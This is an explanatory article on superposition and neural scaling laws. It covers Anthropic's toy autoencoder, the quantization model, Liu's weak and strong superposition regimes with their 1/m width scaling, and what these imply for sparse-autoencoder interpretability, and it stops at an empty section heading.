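# Yizhou Liu's toy models of neural scaling and what they imply for interpretability and AI forecasting

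## Superposition, scaling laws and the two models Liu started from

Yizhou Liu is a doctoral student in mechanical engineering at MIT who works with Jeff Gore on ecosystems and on what he calls the physics of AI. He asks why a large language model's error falls as a power law as the model grows, and what sets the exponent. His main answer comes from a paper he wrote with Gore and Ziming Liu, which was a runner-up for best paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

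A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and the model's loss is the average penalty. No model can eliminate all of this loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is called the reducible loss.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of m numbers called a hidden state, and m is the model's width. (Depth, ℓ, is the number of layers that process the list.) A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates loss to size, data, training time or compute. For width it looks like this:

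loss = floor + c/m^α

The exponent α determines how fast the reducible loss falls as width grows, and the coefficient c sets its overall size. Doubling the width halves the reducible loss if α = 1, but removes only about 7% of it if α = 0.1. A theory that gets the exponent wrong therefore has little practical use, because it mispredicts how much a wider model will improve.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word is a surname" or "this clause is about music". Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of hidden states, so the further the hidden state points that way, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of m dimensions holds only m mutually perpendicular directions. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models have to represent more than fifty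 thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in a few thousand dimensions at most. A model must therefore either leave most features out or give them directions that overlap. Representing more features than the space has dimensions is called superposition.

### Anthropic's autoencoder

The standard small model of superposition comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether a network can compress many features into few dimensions and then recover them. They had no list of the true features of language, so they created synthetic data whose features they knew.

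Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has one weight matrix W, whose i-th row W_i is the direction that it gives to feature i. It compresses the n numbers to m and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The term b is a list of adjustable offsets, called biases. (Elhage and colleagues write W the other way round, as h = Wx.) Training reduces the squared difference between y and x, with more weight on the features that the experimenters marked as important.

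Written out for a single feature, the reconstruction is

y_i = ReLU(x_i‖W_i‖² + Σ x_j(W_i·W_j) + b_i), summing over all j other than i.

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the error in reading feature i caused by its overlap with the other active features.

Three equally important features in two dimensions are enough to see the trade. The network can give two of them perpendicular directions and ignore the third. Or it can keep all three, as arrows of length 1 at 120° to each other, so that each pair overlaps by −1/2. Suppose for simplicity that a feature is either fully on (1) or off (0), and set the biases to zero. The squared errors are then:

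| Features on | Ignore one feature (average) | Triangle, no ReLU | Triangle with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two | 2/3 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
| Three | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Superposition is useful in the top row, where only feature 1 is on. The triangle produces the readings 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets both negative readings to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. When all three features are on, the arrows cancel, the hidden state is zero and the network loses them all.

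So superposition works better when features rarely coincide. If each feature is on in 10% of inputs, the triangle with ReLU has an average error of about 0.017. Ignoring a feature gives an error of 0.10, or 0.09 if the bias supplies that feature's average value. The triangle has a lower error than either alternative as long as each feature is on in fewer than a third of inputs.

The linear network, without the ReLU, gets nothing out of this. Shrinking the three arrows and choosing the best biases brings its triangle down to 0.09, which is a dead heat with ignoring a feature. Once the features differ in importance it does better to ignore the least important one. Elhage and colleagues explain the general case by splitting the linear network's loss into two terms:

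Σ I_i(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ I_j(W_i·W_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. They call the first term feature benefit, since it shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second interference. In a linear network every overlap costs something, whether positive or negative, and the cost always eats up the benefit. With the ReLU, and one feature on at a time, a negative overlap costs nothing.

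Negative biases counter the errors caused by positive overlaps. Five features in two dimensions form a pentagon, in which neighbouring arrows overlap by about +0.31. Turning on one feature therefore produces small positive readings for its two neighbours, which the ReLU lets through. A negative bias pushes these readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading, and longer arrows compensate for this. The correction is exact at only one feature strength, so weakly active features come out too weak or vanish. The trained networks ended up with a slight negative bias.

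The experiments support this account. With 20 features in 5 dimensions, the linear network always kept the 5 most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same on dense data, but as the data became sparser it represented more and more features, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and then in more complicated shapes. The changes were often abrupt. With just two features in one dimension, the best arrangement jumps from ignoring one feature to superposing both as sparsity or importance crosses a threshold.

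These results concern how superposition depends on the data, specifically on how rare the features are, how much they matter and whether they tend to occur together. Width plays little part in them. Elhage and colleagues found that when all features are alike, doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features learned. For their purposes that was a reason to stop worrying about width, and they did not ask how the loss falls as m grows. They also found it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from a network this small, and suspected that the tidy geometry is partly a quirk of the set-up. The arithmetic above is the part most likely to carry over, because it needs only sparse features, overlapping directions and a non-linearity, and language models certainly have the last of these.

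### The quantization model

The other starting point is a theory of scaling laws with no geometry in it at all. Eric Michaud, also a doctoral student at MIT, developed it with Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark. Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, were trying to reconcile two facts: the average loss of language models falls smoothly with scale, yet particular abilities often appear suddenly. They conjectured that:

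- what a network has to learn comes in discrete pieces, or quanta (a fact, a skill, an algorithm), and a network has either learned a given quantum or not;
- some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first, so scaling up just means getting further down a fixed list;
- the frequency with which prediction calls on each quantum follows a power law.

The scaling law follows in a few lines. Let the k-th quantum on the list matter for a fraction p_k of predictions, with p_k proportional to 1/k^a. Here a is the frequency exponent, and it has to be greater than 1 for the fractions of an endless list to add up to 1. (Michaud and colleagues write α + 1 for a.) Assume that each prediction depends on exactly one quantum, and that the loss on it is high before the network learns that quantum and low afterwards, with the same two values for every quantum. A network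 that has learned the first n quanta then has

loss = low + (high − low) × Σ p_k, summing over k > n.

The reducible loss is the summed frequency of everything that the network has not learned. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

∫ k^(−a) dk from n to ∞ = n^(−(a−1))/(a − 1)

so the loss is a power law in n with exponent a − 1.

To relate n to measurable quantities, suppose every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the exponent for parameters is also a − 1. For data, suppose a network needs to see τ relevant examples before it learns a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of the k-th quantum, so learning stops at the n for which D·p_n = τ. That makes n proportional to D^(1/a), and the exponent for data is (a − 1)/a. Training time has the same exponent as data if the number of steps needed to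 learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

The data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, because each further quantum is rarer than the one before and so takes more text to appear often enough to be learned. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier scaling studies and found those results too messy to confirm or refute it.

They then designed a task that satisfies the assumptions. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the group contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. In "multitask sparse parity", the network receives 100 random bits and has to output the parity of three of them. There are 500 subtasks, each with its own fixed trio of bits, and another 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, identify the subtask. Parity is a good choice because two of the three bits give no information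 about the answer, which leaves little room for partly learning a subtask. The i-th subtask came up with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.4.

The networks had a single hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of subtask frequency. Averaging the loss over all 500 subtasks gave a smooth curve close to a power law, which shows that a smooth scaling law can be made up entirely of sudden drops.

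The exponents fit less well. With a = 1.4, the theory predicts 0.4 for parameters and about 0.29 for data and training steps, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45 for steps. They attribute this partly to rare subtasks taking less time to learn than expected, with learning time scaling as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Using −0.81 in the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35, which leaves more than half of the gap. The finite number of subtasks probably contributes too. There are only 500, so the loss approaches zero as the last one is learned, which steepens the curve towards the end.

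When they varied a, the parameter exponent was below a − 1 for small a and above it for large a, and the data exponent was well above the prediction for small a. They suspect that stopping training early to avoid overfitting prevented the network from learning subtasks it was about to learn. When they counted the subtasks learned after that point, n was consistent with D^(1/a). The mechanism is therefore right, but the predicted exponents are approximate even on data designed to fit the model.

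The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on the six smaller models of Pythia, an open family of language models. The seventh and largest model did not fit the trend. If the theory is right, a should be about 1.083. To test this, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicts well and grouped them by how similarly the model's parameters would have to change to improve each prediction. They treated each group as a candidate quantum. The group sizes decreased with an exponent of about 1.24, which they estimated was uncertain by 0.2 or more.

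They call this roughly compatible, and it is, but the test could hardly have failed, because an a of 1.24 ± 0.2 allows any scaling exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. The same method underestimated a on sparse parity, giving about 1.1 when the true value is 1.4.

Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness their riskiest assumption. On most tokens, the loss of the Pythia models improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. This fits the theory if those tokens depend on many quanta, but almost any smooth curve can be explained as many small jumps in this way, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

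### Two ways to run out of room

In the quantization model, a network either handles an item perfectly or not at all, and one too small for the whole list drops the rarest items. In Anthropic's autoencoder, this corresponds to weak superposition, where a model represents roughly its m most frequent features and ignores the others. The same derivation applies with n = m, so the loss should fall with width with exponent a − 1. For language models, this differs from Michaud's claim because a model's parameter count does not grow in proportion to its width. Yizhou Liu and colleagues observe that earlier theories of scaling mostly seem to assume weak superposition without saying so.

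The triangle and the pentagon are examples of strong superposition, in which a model represents nearly all features using overlapping directions. Since almost no features are missing, the loss must come from interference between features rather than from the summed frequency of the missing ones. Neither Elhage and colleagues nor Michaud and colleagues had worked out how this interference shrinks as a model gets wider. To study this, Yizhou Liu and colleagues used Anthropic's autoencoder, gave its features power-law frequencies, and added a training setting that moves the network between weak and strong superposition.

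## Liu's toy model and how well it matches real language models

Yizhou Liu and colleagues kept the design of Anthropic's autoencoder and changed the data and one part of the training.

Yizhou Liu and colleagues made all features matter equally but let some be active more often than others, whereas in Anthropic's data all features were equally likely to be active and some mattered more. The probability p_i that feature i is active falls with its rank i, usually in proportion to 1/i^a. An active feature takes a random strength between 0 and 2.

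The experimenter controls superposition by changing the weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. Here the weights are the arrows W_i. Frequent features keep their arrows because errors on them occur often enough for training to counteract the shrinkage, while the arrows of rare features shrink to zero. Strong decay therefore produces weak superposition. Negative decay makes the arrows grow, so even rare features keep one and superposition is strong. Elhage and colleagues had increased superposition by making the data sparser, which also changes the size of the loss. Changing the decay instead allows a comparison of weak and strong superposition on identical data.

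The networks had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100, with decay settings from −1 to 1.

### Weak superposition: loss from missing features

A feature without an arrow costs nothing while it is off. When it is on, the network misses it entirely, and the squared error is the square of its strength, which averages 4/3 for strengths between 0 and 2. If the network represents the m most frequent features perfectly, then

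loss ≈ (4/3) × Σ p_i, summing over i > m.

This is the same sum as in the quantization model, so when a > 1 and the list of features is long, the loss falls as a power law with exponent a − 1. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

Liu's exponent is for width, whereas Michaud's is for parameters. Parameter counts in real model families grow roughly as width to the power 2.5, so Michaud's measured parameter exponent of 0.083 would imply an a of about 1.2 instead of 1.083.

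### Strong superposition: loss from overlap

The triangle avoided errors from a single active feature because all its overlaps were negative. But in m dimensions, at most 2m arrows can be arranged without any positive overlaps, so a network that packs 1,000 features into 100 dimensions must have many positive overlaps. The loss then depends on how large a typical overlap is.

An arrow of length 1 pointing in a random direction has one component along each of m perpendicular axes. The squares of these components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/m. If one of the axes lies along a second arrow, the component along that axis is the overlap between the two arrows, so the mean squared overlap is 1/m.

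If feature j is active with strength v and feature i is off, the reading for feature i is v(W_i·W_j) instead of zero, and the squared error averages v²/m. With several active features, the errors have random signs and mostly don't reinforce each other, so the total squared error is still proportional to 1/m. The ReLU and a negative bias filter out much of this interference. But the best bias shrinks in proportion to the typical overlap, which is about 1/√m, so the filtering changes the coefficient but leaves the exponent at 1.

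Training cannot improve much on random directions. A theorem called the Welch bound states that n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For 1,000 features, this bound is 0.099 at width 10 and 0.0090 at width 100, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for random arrows. The bound doesn't depend on the frequencies p_i, which is why Yizhou Liu and colleagues call the scaling robust. With strong superposition, their networks had exponents close to 1 for a broad class of frequency distributions.

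The robustness fails when frequencies are so skewed that a few features account for most of the activity, because the network can then lower its loss by arranging those features better than the rest. In the ideal arrangement, every pair of arrows overlaps by the same small amount, which is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 arrows, or roughly m²/2, in m dimensions. The frequent features in the trained networks came close to this arrangement. Most of the remaining loss then comes from features ranked below about m²/2. Their summed frequency is the same tail as before, but it starts at m²/2 instead of m, which gives an exponent of 2(a − 1). This exponent exceeds 1 when a is above 1.5.

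The practical difference between the regimes is large. Here is the reducible loss that remains after the width quadruples, assuming an endless list of features:

| Frequency exponent a | Weak superposition | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 76% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |

With a = 1.5, quadrupling the width halves the loss in the weak regime (4^−0.5 = 1/2) and quarters it in the strong one. The weak-regime exponent assumes an endless list of features. With only 1,000 features and a = 1.5, the weak-regime sum falls with an exponent of about 0.62 between widths 10 and 100 instead of 0.5.

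### The width below which 1/m fails

The argument for 1/m assumes that every feature has an arrow, which the decay setting ensured in the 2025 experiments. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Yizhou Liu and Gore (2026) removed that setting to see what the network does without it. In the basic experiments, they gave the network 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of E active at once.

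Dropping a feature costs about (4/3)·E/n, whatever the width. Keeping it costs interference. Guo and colleagues approximate the interference as Gaussian noise, and for a wide network that keeps everything they get a cost per feature of about

(2/3) · (E²/(nm)) · ln(n/E).

The noise on each reading is proportional to E/m, and the second factor of E arises because the noise affects each of the E active features. The logarithm comes from the bias, which has to be more negative when there are more inactive features to suppress, and a more negative bias distorts the active features more.

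Widening the network reduces the loss from representing a feature but not the loss from dropping it. The two losses are equal at a width of m = E·ln(n/E)/2. The network needs about twice that width to represent every feature, because each extra feature also adds noise to the others. The critical width is therefore roughly E·ln(n/E), or about 265 for E = 50 and n = 10,000. The trained networks represented every feature by a width of 350.

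Above the critical width, the loss fell approximately as 1/m, as the earlier paper had found. Below it, the loss fell only slowly with width, and the network gave some features long arrows and others arrows of almost no length, even though all the features were alike. These narrow networks were not in weak superposition either, since they always represented more than m features. The 2025 experiments probably all used networks wider than the critical width, which is only about 7 for 1,000 features with an average of one active at a time.

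Guo and colleagues also revise some details of the earlier paper. The loss grows roughly as the square of the number of active features, not linearly. Frequent features get shorter arrows than rare ones, not longer ones, but their arrows overlap less with the others. These corrections change the coefficient but not the exponent. Unequal frequencies also raise the critical width. Features divide sharply into kept and dropped only up to a frequency exponent of about 1, beyond which arrow length varies continuously with rank.

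### Four families of language models

The last step of a language model resembles the second half of the autoencoder. The model multiplies its final hidden state by an output matrix, which has one row of m numbers per token, to get a score for each possible next token. Liu and colleagues treated the tokens as features and the rows of this matrix as those features' arrows. They looked at four families of open models: Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen, and Pythia.

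Essentially every token in the models had a row of appreciable length, which counts as strong superposition if tokens are the features. The mean squared overlap between rows was close to 1/m, but the data were noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit an exponent to them.

Liu and his coauthors fitted the language models' loss to the formula floor + c/m^α, where m is the model's width, and got α = 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived a width exponent from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how loss depends on parameters and data. In that study, the reducible loss falls with the parameter count N with an exponent of about 0.35. Since N grows as about m^2.52, the exponent for width is 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are slightly below the toy model's 1, but the difference is small in practice, because doubling the width leaves 53% of the reducible loss at an exponent of 0.91 and 50% at an exponent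 of 1.

Under weak superposition, loss would fall much more slowly as models get wider. Token frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, so a is about 1, and the summed frequency of the ignored tokens is proportional to ln(n/m), which isn't a power law. With 50,000 tokens, widening a model from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions would reduce the loss by only about 35%, whereas the fitted exponent of 0.91 implies a reduction of about 72%. If tokens are anything like the right features, the loss data clearly favour the strong regime.

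Michaud's parameter exponent of 0.083 appears to conflict with the width exponent of 0.91, which translates into about 0.36 for parameters, even though both studies used Pythia. The loss floor probably explains the difference. Suppose the floor is 2 and the reducible loss is 1. If doubling the width halves the reducible loss, the true exponent is 1, but the total loss falls only from 3 to 2.5, so a power law fitted to the total would have an exponent of about 0.26. Exponents fitted with and without a floor are therefore not comparable, and a theory can match one but not the other.

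### From the autoencoder to a transformer

Yizhou Liu and colleagues call their mapping from features to tokens naive. The autoencoder reconstructs several active features it was given, whereas a language model predicts one token it wasn't given, using grammar, topic and facts about the world. Those are also features, but they have no rows in the output matrix.

Two things weaken this objection. Tokens alone outnumber the dimensions, so counting abstract features too would only make the crowding worse. The 1/m argument also assumes very little about what the features are, and it doesn't depend on squared error. If a model's scores are nearly right, small errors in them raise the logarithmic penalty by about half the variance of those errors, so the penalty still depends on the squared overlap.

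The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. Random arrows have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained output matrix would pass the same test. Better measurements would hardly help, because the Welch bound for 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions is only 8% below the random value. The measurement is consistent with the theory, which predicts 1/m whether training arranges the rows carefully or leaves them scattered, but it cannot show that the overlaps cause the loss. In their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that all the evidence from the output matrix supports a particular reading of that matrix but does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. They would like to see tests of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change, which would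 be much harder to pass by accident.

Depth is a more serious confounder, since the wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, note that a transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, and that the autoencoder's single bottleneck doesn't directly describe what a deep network does. If N grows as m^2.52, depth must grow as about m^0.52. A loss that depended only on depth and fell as 1/ℓ would then appear to have a width exponent of 0.52. That is too low to explain the measured values, but a mixture of 1/m and 1/ℓ would produce an apparent exponent between 0.52 and 1, where both measurements lie. The fits therefore don't establish that width alone is responsible. Yizhou Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, have since fitted separate terms for width and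 depth, but they acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to be conclusive.

The autoencoder also only stores features, while a language model computes new ones from them, which seems to require more width. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute d pairwise ANDs, each of which is active only when two given features are both on. If only a few of these outputs are active at once, about log d dimensions are enough to store them. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any ordering of the outputs needs a width of at least about √(d log d).

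Training can also settle on a different solution when the task is computation rather than storage. In an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also in the survey, a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When trained on squared error, it handled half of the features and dropped the rest, much as in weak superposition. It shared its neurons among all the features only when the penalty grew faster than the square of the error. It isn't obvious which of these storage and computation cases a transformer layer resembles.

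The features in the 2025 experiments are independent of one another, unlike those of language. Guo and colleagues tested a simple kind of correlation, in which the number of active features varies more from input to input than chance would produce. The transition to full representation still occurred, but at a larger width and with a higher loss. They treated every pair of features alike, however, so their data contain no clusters like the features that turn on together whenever a text is about music. Yizhou Liu and colleagues had supported 1/m scaling with a geometric argument and experiments but had not solved the model. Guo and colleagues partly fill this gap with a Gaussian approximation that predicts both the transition and the loss fairly well. It slightly overestimates the loss because trained networks produce fewer large positive errors than Gaussian noise would.

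Yizhou Liu and colleagues imposed strong superposition on the autoencoder through its weight decay setting, and did not explain why real language models also end up in that regime. This is puzzling because developers usually train language models with some positive weight decay, which pushes the autoencoder towards weak superposition.

Guo and colleagues give part of the answer. If a network with m perpendicular arrows adds one more feature directly opposite an existing one, the benefit is proportional to p, the probability that the new feature is active. The harm is proportional to the probability that both features are active, which is about p² if they are independent. For rare features the benefit always outweighs the harm, so some superposition is better than none.

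Whether a model represents every feature depends on the critical width. Taking E·ln(n/E) at face value, a model with 4,000 dimensions and 50,000 features is wide enough as long as fewer than about 1,000 features are active at once. With a million features, the limit is about 530. Those limits seem generous for tokens, but nobody has reliably counted how many features a language model has or how many it uses at once. The best hint from real models is a distillation experiment by Sarkar and Deka, cited by Guo and colleagues, in which networks trained to imitate a language model hit a loss floor if they were narrower than a critical width of the same form.

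## What the toy model implies for finding features with sparse autoencoders

A language model in strong superposition has overlapping features in its hidden states, so researchers have to separate them to find out what the model represents. Their standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the hidden states of a finished model. It expands a hidden state h into a long list of activations z and then rebuilds h from them, whereas Anthropic's autoencoder squeezes a long list of features into a few dimensions.

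z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = c + Σ z_j d_j

The first line is the encoder, with a weight matrix E and biases b. The second is the decoder, which adds up directions d_j from a learned dictionary, plus a constant c. Researchers call each dictionary entry, together with its activation, a latent. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty with an adjustable weight λ. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only a set number of the largest activations. Either way, only a few latents are active on each token, and their average number is called L0. The hope is that each d_j ends up pointing along the arrow of one real feature.

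This design assumes superposition. If a model had at most m features in perpendicular directions, rotating the axes would separate them, and a dictionary would not need more than m entries. When there are more entries than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of entries reproduce the same hidden state, so the sparsity requirement is needed to select one.

Yizhou Liu has written little about interpretability. In one sentence of their 2025 paper, he and his colleagues acknowledge that encouraging superposition may make models harder to interpret and complicate AI safety. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a blog post that combines his papers on scaling, he adds that superposition may also be a source of creativity, because interference that is noise in one context may be a useful signal in another and might help a model connect features when it learns new skills. He tests neither idea and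 derives nothing about sparse autoencoders, so any implications for them must be inferred from his results.

### Reading one feature

The simplest way to read feature i is to measure how far the hidden state extends along W_i. If every feature's vector has length 1, this measurement equals the feature's strength plus interference from other features, as in Anthropic's autoencoder before the bias and the ReLU.

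If k other features are active at strength 1 in a model of width m, the interference has a typical size of √(k/m), because random overlaps have a mean square of 1/m. For k = 40, the typical interference is 0.2 at a width of 1,000 and 0.1 at a width of 4,000.

Noise of 0.2 looks harmless next to a signal of 1. But almost all features are off at any moment, and every one of them gets a noisy reading too. Suppose the model has 50,000 features and a reading above 0.5 counts as "on". Treating the noise as Gaussian gives:

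| Width | Noise | Inactive features that read as "on" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 310 |
| 2,000 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

At a width of 1,000, the false alarms outnumber the 40 active features. Quadrupling the width only halves the noise, but it almost eliminates the false alarms. Weakly active features would fall below the threshold at any of these widths.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder can't avoid this noise, because it also takes a linear reading and then applies a threshold. When activity is spread evenly across all directions, the best linear reading of a feature is along the feature's own direction.

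### Why sparse inference can do better

Interference seems random when you look at one feature alone, but the other active features determine it exactly. Sparse inference uses this by searching for a small set of features that together reproduce the whole hidden state.

For example, a dictionary might have three entries in two dimensions, A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.8, −0.6), and the hidden state might be (1, 0). Reading each feature directly with a dot product gives 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so all three look active. But A at strength 1 reproduces the state exactly, as do B and C together at strength 0.625 each. Sparse inference returns A alone because its total activation is 1, compared with 1.25 for B and C.

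If B and C were on at 0.625, the hidden state would be the same and the answer would be wrong. Such ambiguities become rare when few features are active in many dimensions. Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees recovery with high probability if the width exceeds some constant times k·ln(n/k). For k = 40 active features out of n = 50,000, k·ln(n/k) is about 285, so sparse inference could plausibly succeed at a width of 1,000, where direct reading fails. Guo and colleagues point out that their critical width has the same form, which suggests that a model wide enough to represent all its features is also roughly wide enough for someone with the right dictionary to decode them.

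In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) give a general argument in three steps that features are recoverable. The first step is a theorem that networks trained for classification recover the variables behind their data up to a linear transformation. The second is compressed sensing. The third uses behavioural tests, such as spotting the odd word out in a list, to check that the extracted features make sense to people. The argument is weakest where the first two steps connect. In an earlier version, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), Klindt and colleagues concede that the theorem assumes as many variables as dimensions, whereas compressed sensing is needed because there are more variables than dimensions.

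Compressed sensing also assumes that the dictionary is known, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn it. Exact sparse inference takes too much computation to run on every hidden state, so the encoder uses a single step instead. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that this single step does not achieve optimal recovery, and evidence that more powerful encoders recover more.

More powerful encoders, however, can improve their reconstructions by fitting the interference, without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found this in *SynthSAEBench*, which tested several designs on large synthetic datasets with known features. One design with this problem used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each from the hidden state before choosing the next.

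### How large the dictionary must be

In an essay from January 2026, Michaud argued that how hard larger models are to interpret depends on what they gain as they grow. If they gain ever rarer features, as in his quantization model, then dictionaries must keep growing and be trained on more and more text, and they may still miss the mechanisms that are new in the larger model. If they gain features that they use often, those features will turn up in any sample of text, which makes interpretation easier.

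In the first case, the resources needed grow quickly with model width. Quadrupling the width multiplies the parameter count by about 32, and in the quantization model the number of quanta grows by the same factor. The rarest of n quanta has a frequency proportional to 1/n^a, so with Michaud's implied a of 1.083, training a dictionary would take about 43 times as much text for the rarest quantum to appear equally often.

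In Liu's strong regime, by contrast, rare features already have arrows in a small model, but their readings are noisy. Widening the model reduces the noise without adding features. A complete dictionary for a small model would then have to be as large as one for a large model, and it would be harder to learn. The number of arrows that can all have the same small overlap with one another grows as about m²/2, where m is the model's width, from 500,000 at a width of 1,000 to 8 million at 4,000. If the features with those arrows are the ones a sparse autoencoder can separate cleanly, the size of a useful dictionary should grow as the square of the width.

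Sparse autoencoders in common use have far fewer entries than that. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the standard ratio of 32 entries per dimension, which gives 73,728 entries for Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2,304 dimensions. Half the square of 2,304 is about 2.7 million.

The m²/2 figure is only a loose guide, though. Equal overlaps are no smaller on average than random ones, so 40 active features cause about as much noise as before. The arrangement does avoid pairs of nearly parallel arrows, whose features are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues also found that networks below the critical width drop the rarest features, so rare features are "already present" only above that width.

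Counting dictionary entries can't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict more usable entries in larger models. A better test would be to choose a rare feature that researchers can label, such as mentions of an obscure physicist, and train a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads one direction) to detect it in models of several widths. If small models lack the feature, the probe should fail on them and begin to work at some larger size. If the feature is present but noisy, the probe should beat chance even on small models, and the noise in its readings should shrink as 1/√m. The test would need a control for probes that detect the rare feature by combining common ones, such as "physicist" and "nineteenth century".

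Another approach is to estimate a network's effective number of features directly, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska et al., 2025) does with sparse autoencoders. Comparing that number across networks of different widths might help, but any errors in the autoencoder's dictionary would carry over to the estimate.

### Features that split, curve or occur together

Both accounts assume a definite list of features, each with one direction, but sparse autoencoders often give a different list at each dictionary size. In early work at Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64 text (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) became three more specific latents in a larger dictionary. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, enlarging a dictionary doesn't necessarily reveal anything new. Feature splitting also makes n, the number of features,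 hard to define outside a toy model.

Models represent some properties as curves or surfaces, called feature manifolds, rather than as single directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how an Anthropic model predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in its hidden space. The dictionary covers this curve with a family of latents, each active over a range of counts. Neighbouring latents overlap heavily, and this overlap carries the information that 41 characters is close to 42. This is a fairly clear case of interference as signal, although Yizhou Liu doesn't use it as an example.

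Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how manifolds could affect a growing dictionary. Suppose that s entries reduce the error on a manifold in proportion to 1/s^β, and that the i-th most common manifold has frequency proportional to 1/i^a. The total error is lowest when manifold i receives entries in proportion to i^(−a/(1 + β)). If a is greater than 1 + β, the most common manifolds take a fixed share of the dictionary however large it is, and the number of manifolds found grows only as the dictionary size to the power (1 + β)/a. With a = 1.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about 6.3 times as many manifolds. A simple curve like the character count can be covered with few entries, so its β is high and it causes little trouble. The problem comes from manifolds with many dimensions,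 and Michaud and his coauthors leave open whether it occurs in real dictionaries.

Even without superposition, a sparse autoencoder can mix correlated features together if its L0, the average number of latents active at a time, is set too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at a time. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder learned all five correctly. With L0 set to 1.8, it mixed some of that one feature into the latents for the other four, even when training started from the correct answer.

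An autoencoder with too few active latents can't represent every feature present, so it reduces its error by mixing features that often occur together into each latent. In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5. The trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Most papers rank autoencoders by reconstruction at a given sparsity, which would have rejected the correct dictionary here. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

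On Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, latents were most useful for detecting known concepts at an L0 of about 200, whereas many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. If roughly 200 features are active at once, direct readings in Gemma-2-2B would have noise of about √(200/2,304) = 0.29. That would make thousands of features very hard to read one at a time, but sparse inference could still work. The estimate is rough because the best L0 probably depends on the size of the dictionary and how finely it splits features.

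### Do the dictionaries find the right features?

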